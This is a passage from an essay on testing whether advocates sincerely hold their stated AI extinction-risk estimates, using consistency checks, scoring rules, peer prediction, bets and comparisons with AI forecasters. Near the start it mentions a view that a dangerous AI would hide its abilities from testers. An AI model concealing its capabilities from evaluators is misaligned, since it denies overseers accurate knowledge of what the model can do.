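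People may also draw opposite conclusions from the same event. If testers had found these abilities, one sceptic would have raised an estimate from 0.02% to 5%, while a worried participant would have lowered one from 60% to 3%, reasoning that a dangerous AI clever enough to have the abilities would probably hide them. Both answers are defensible, so an advocate should say in advance which way she would move, because otherwise she can treat any result as confirmation.

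It also matters who decides whether the event has happened. One sceptic in the study thought safety organisations had "powerful incentives" to conclude that a model had met the criteria. An advocate's indicator is more convincing if someone who doesn't share her worries will judge whether it has been met.

### Checking that the numbers fit together

A conditional forecast can reveal a contradiction straight away. If c is the chance of the indicator, and the advocate's estimate of extinction would be a if it happened and b if it didn't, her headline figure must be

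c × a + (1 − c) × b

In the model statement, the indicator has a 20% chance of occurring, and her estimate is 20% if it occurs and 10% if it doesn't. The weighted average is 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 10% = 12%, which matches the headline. If she had given the indicator a 50% chance and said it would raise her estimate to 30%, that case would contribute 15 percentage points, more than the entire 12%. Her estimate without the indicator would then have to be −6%, which is impossible.

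The table shows what the check does with an advocate who believes 5% and wants to say 20%.

| What she does | Chance of indicator | Estimate if it happens | Estimate if it doesn't | Average | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers honestly | 20% | 13% | 3% | 5% | 5% |
| Inflates only the headline | 20% | 13% | 3% | 5% | 20% |
| Inflates all three extinction figures | 20% | 52% | 12% | 20% | 20% |

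Checking an advocate's figures against each other exposes her if she changes only the headline figure, but not if she multiplies every extinction figure by four. Waiting until 2030 won't necessarily help either. If the indicator hasn't occurred by then, an honest advocate lowers her estimate from 5% to 3% and a dishonest one lowers hers from 20% to 12%, as each had promised. The check still makes lying harder, because the dishonest advocate has to keep a whole set of false numbers consistent across interviews.

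Honest people sometimes state probabilities that contradict each other. Rosenberg and colleagues checked 647 sets of forecasts and found six that remained impossible or that the participant declined to revise. They dropped those six, along with seven more that implied a probability of exactly 0% or 100%, which they thought were mistakes. A contradiction is therefore a reason to ask a speaker about her numbers, and is suspicious only if she won't fix them.

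### Paying for honesty when the truth never arrives

Proper scoring rules reward honest forecasts only if someone eventually learns the outcome, and even then delay can distort the answers. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) uses the example of a volcano. Judges can score a forecast as soon as the volcano erupts, but may have to wait 20 years to confirm that it hasn't. Suppose a forecaster believes an eruption has a 5% chance and values a payment in 20 years half as much as one now. Under a Brier-type payment, her best answer is about 9.5%, because the score she gets if the volcano erupts matters more to her. The paper reports strong experimental evidence that people respond to such incentives, and concludes that the problem is especially hard to fix when an event could happen at any time. AI disasters short of extinction are events of this kind.

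One way to shorten the wait is to score people before their forecasts resolve. *Save 2050* (2026) compares this to futures trading, in which traders settle gains and losses every day instead of waiting for delivery. Judges would periodically compare forecasts about 2050 with early indicators and later forecasters' views. This rewards an advocate for predicting where opinion will go, which is the same as predicting the truth only if opinion becomes more accurate.

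**Reciprocal scoring** judges forecasts against another group's answers instead of the unknown truth. Organisers divide good forecasters into two teams that don't communicate, and pay each person more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median. If a forecaster expects the other team to work hard and answer honestly, her best guess about their median is her best guess about the truth.

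Karger and colleagues compared three ways of awarding prizes to 1,284 people who answered ten questions on topics such as oil prices, the weather and COVID-19 cases. One group could win a prize for accuracy, another for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a third in a random draw. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the third. On a second measure, the accuracy group did slightly better than the matching group.

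This is encouraging, but the superforecasters on the panel knew that their forecasts would be compared with real outcomes. Teams forecasting extinction would not have that reason to be accurate. Suppose everyone on both teams believes 5% but expects the others to say 20% because it is the fashionable answer. Each person does best by saying 20%, so they all say it and win. The published result would look confident and unanimous even though everyone believes the probability is 5%.

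Karger and colleagues recognise this danger and call their method "not knave-proof". They suggest choosing people with strong records, keeping team membership anonymous and watching how people reason. They also point out that someone who has read an obscure article has a reason to ignore it if the other team won't have seen it. A large opposing team reduces this problem. If it has 50 people, each with an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that nobody finds it is only about 0.5%. But a large team wouldn't help when an AI company employee knows about an alarming unpublished test, because outsiders have almost no chance of finding it.

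**Peer prediction** scores a person's answer by how well it predicts someone else's. Suppose two researchers each examine different evidence about an AI model and privately find it worrying or reassuring. The organiser knows that if one researcher finds the model worrying, there is a 70% chance that the other does too. If one finds it reassuring, the chance that the other finds it worrying is 30%. When the first researcher reports "worrying", the organiser predicts a 70% chance that the second will report the same, and the first researcher receives the Brier penalty for that prediction.

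If the second researcher is honest, a first researcher who finds the evidence worrying expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying so and 0.37 for saying "reassuring", so the first does better by being honest too. But if both agree to say "worrying" whatever they find, the penalty falls to 0.09, which is lower than when both tell the truth.

*Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) names this as one of two main obstacles to using peer prediction. The other is that the organiser must already know how people's evidence is related, which nobody knows for AI extinction. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) proposes payments that reward truthful answers more than any other stable pattern of answers. It also cites an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which people answered truthfully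 more often for a fixed fee than for peer-prediction payments.

In the **Bayesian truth serum**, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, each person gives their own answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. The organiser rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted, and separately rewards accurate predictions. The reasoning is that people treat their own view as some evidence of what others think. Someone who believes the risk is high will therefore expect that view to be more common than other people suppose, and so expect the honest answer to score best. The organiser doesn't need to know how the evidence is related.

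Suppose 100 researchers say whether they put the risk at 10% or more. If 30 say yes and the average prediction was 20%, the serum gives "yes" a score of ln(30/20), or about 0.41. Now suppose 30 of the researchers who said no secretly agree to say yes instead. They correctly predict that 60% will say yes, while everyone else still predicts 20%. The average prediction (a geometric mean) rises to about 28%, and the score for "yes" rises to about 0.77. Those who still honestly say no score about −0.49.

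The Bayesian truth serum works better when people have no common reason to lie. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* reports a study in which people said which brand names and scientific terms they recognised. A third of the items didn't exist. The scoring heavily penalised people who claimed to know the invented items, and paying people by their scores made them more truthful. But many people care far more about what the world thinks about AI than about whether it thinks they recognise a brand, and that can give them a common reason to lie.

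*Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014) points out that models of this sort assume people want only the payment and don't care how anyone uses their answers. That assumption fails for someone who hopes her answer will help pass a law. A $100 prize is unlikely to change her answer if she thinks a higher average could save lives. These methods are therefore best suited to discouraging laziness and careless guesses on a panel, and can't verify what any one advocate believes.

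### Betting on the end of the world

A bet gives people a personal reason to be honest, but someone who bets on extinction can't collect if they win. The usual solution is to pay the worried person first. In *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Caplan describes paying Yudkowsky $100 in 2017. If AI hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* reports Caplan's later bet with Greg Colbourn, who received $250 and will owe $500 on the same date.

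Ignoring interest, the worried person gains on average if the chance of having to repay is below 50%. Accepting the bet is therefore some evidence that the person believes AI will probably end the world by 2030. But the bet is also a loan, which in Yudkowsky's case costs about 5.5% a year above inflation. Someone might accept those terms without expecting the world to end, because they needed the money or thought the publicity was worth $100.

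These bets can't distinguish 60% from 95%, since both would make the terms attractive. They also can't expose someone who says 20% but believes 5%, because she should refuse them at either probability. Without interest, a repayment of $115 for every $100 would separate the two beliefs, because someone who believed 20% would expect to repay $92 and someone who believed 5% would expect to repay about $109. But over ten years, a difference of two percentage points in the yearly interest rate changes a fair repayment by about 22%, which is more than the difference between the two beliefs changes it.

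The sceptic also has to trust the worried person to keep enough money to repay. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes a larger bet with a deadline at the end of 2027. Colbourn had put the chance of doom at about 90% if AGI arrived, and expected AGI within five years. The other bettor put the yearly risk of extinction at one in ten million. A commenter objected that Colbourn would do better to give money directly to PauseAI than to set aside at least twice as much as security. If a worried person has to lock up more than she receives, she has less to spend before the catastrophe she expects, so refusing the bet is weak evidence of what she believes.

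### Comparing an estimate with AI forecasters

An advocate's figure is easier to assess if people can compare it with forecasts of the same outcome by someone who doesn't know her. On 11 September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, a dashboard of AI models' forecasts. It publishes the median forecast of the four eligible models that score highest on an index of AI capabilities, with no more than one from each model family. According to *AIRO* (2026), the models make new forecasts every week. Each chooses its own web searches, reads what it finds, and gives its probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources.

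The table compares the launch figures with the median answers the institute's human experts gave in May and June. Both concern an AI-caused catastrophe that kills about 10% or more of the world's people.

| By the end of | AI models | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

For 2050, the individual models' forecasts ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The institute also collected forecasts that assumed AI capabilities six months later would be at the 75th percentile of the models' own predictions. That assumption raised the forecast probability of a catastrophe by 2030 by a factor of about 1.4.

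If an advocate puts this outcome at 40% by 2050, a journalist can ask what she knows that the models leave out. She may have a good answer, so the difference between her estimate and the models' can't show that she is lying. Comparing the estimates also doesn't help catch an advocate who believes 1% and says 6%.

The four models aren't very independent. At launch, two were from OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro) and two from Anthropic (Fable 5.1 and Opus 5), and all four can read the same public statements. Their skill also may not carry over to these questions. One model matched superforecasters on the institute's general forecasting test in July, but Alexander reports that AI models did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier. He adds that the best human and AI forecasters keep underestimating AI. In the summer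 of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and OpenAI published a solution to one in September.

### What a forecaster's record can support

Public records make it harder for people to quietly drop or reword their predictions. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) links news stories to dated claims about AI, such as Jensen Huang's prediction that it would pass every test by 2029, and archives the stories. But even a recorded prediction is hard to grade if the speaker said only that something "could" happen.

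In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders expected slightly faster progress.

| Who | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Todd | 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
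| Todd | 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Over 1,000 AI researchers, in 2024 | AI solves a mathematics problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd judged that three of his formal forecasts fell within his stated range and two were much too slow. Publishing his misses makes his scoring more credible, though he chose which forecasts to include.

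This record is a good reason to distrust anyone who is confident that AI will advance slowly, but it is a much weaker guide to whether AI will kill everyone. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions from its 2022 tournament with their estimates of long-term risks, and found that the correlations were all close to zero. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change. That rule would give extinction zero probability and would appear accurate in every year before an extinction happened.

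People can also agree about AI progress but disagree about the danger. In Rosenberg and colleagues' study, the sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%. They disagreed about whether such systems would develop deadly goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Correctly forecasting AI test scores is therefore little evidence that someone is right about those questions.

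Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that better forecasts would be worth having even if they helped only with planning one to five years ahead. That seems right, since governments make most of their AI decisions on that timescale. For longer-term risks, conditional forecasts suggest how much a short-term forecasting record should count. Someone who shared the institute's median expert forecasts for an AI catastrophe by 2050 (1% after slow progress to 2030, 5% after rapid progress) should move from about 1% to about 5% if they had expected slow progress and now expect rapid progress. Moving from 5% to Yudkowsky's 95% would take arguments, about what the resulting AI systems would do, that no forecasting record has tested yet.
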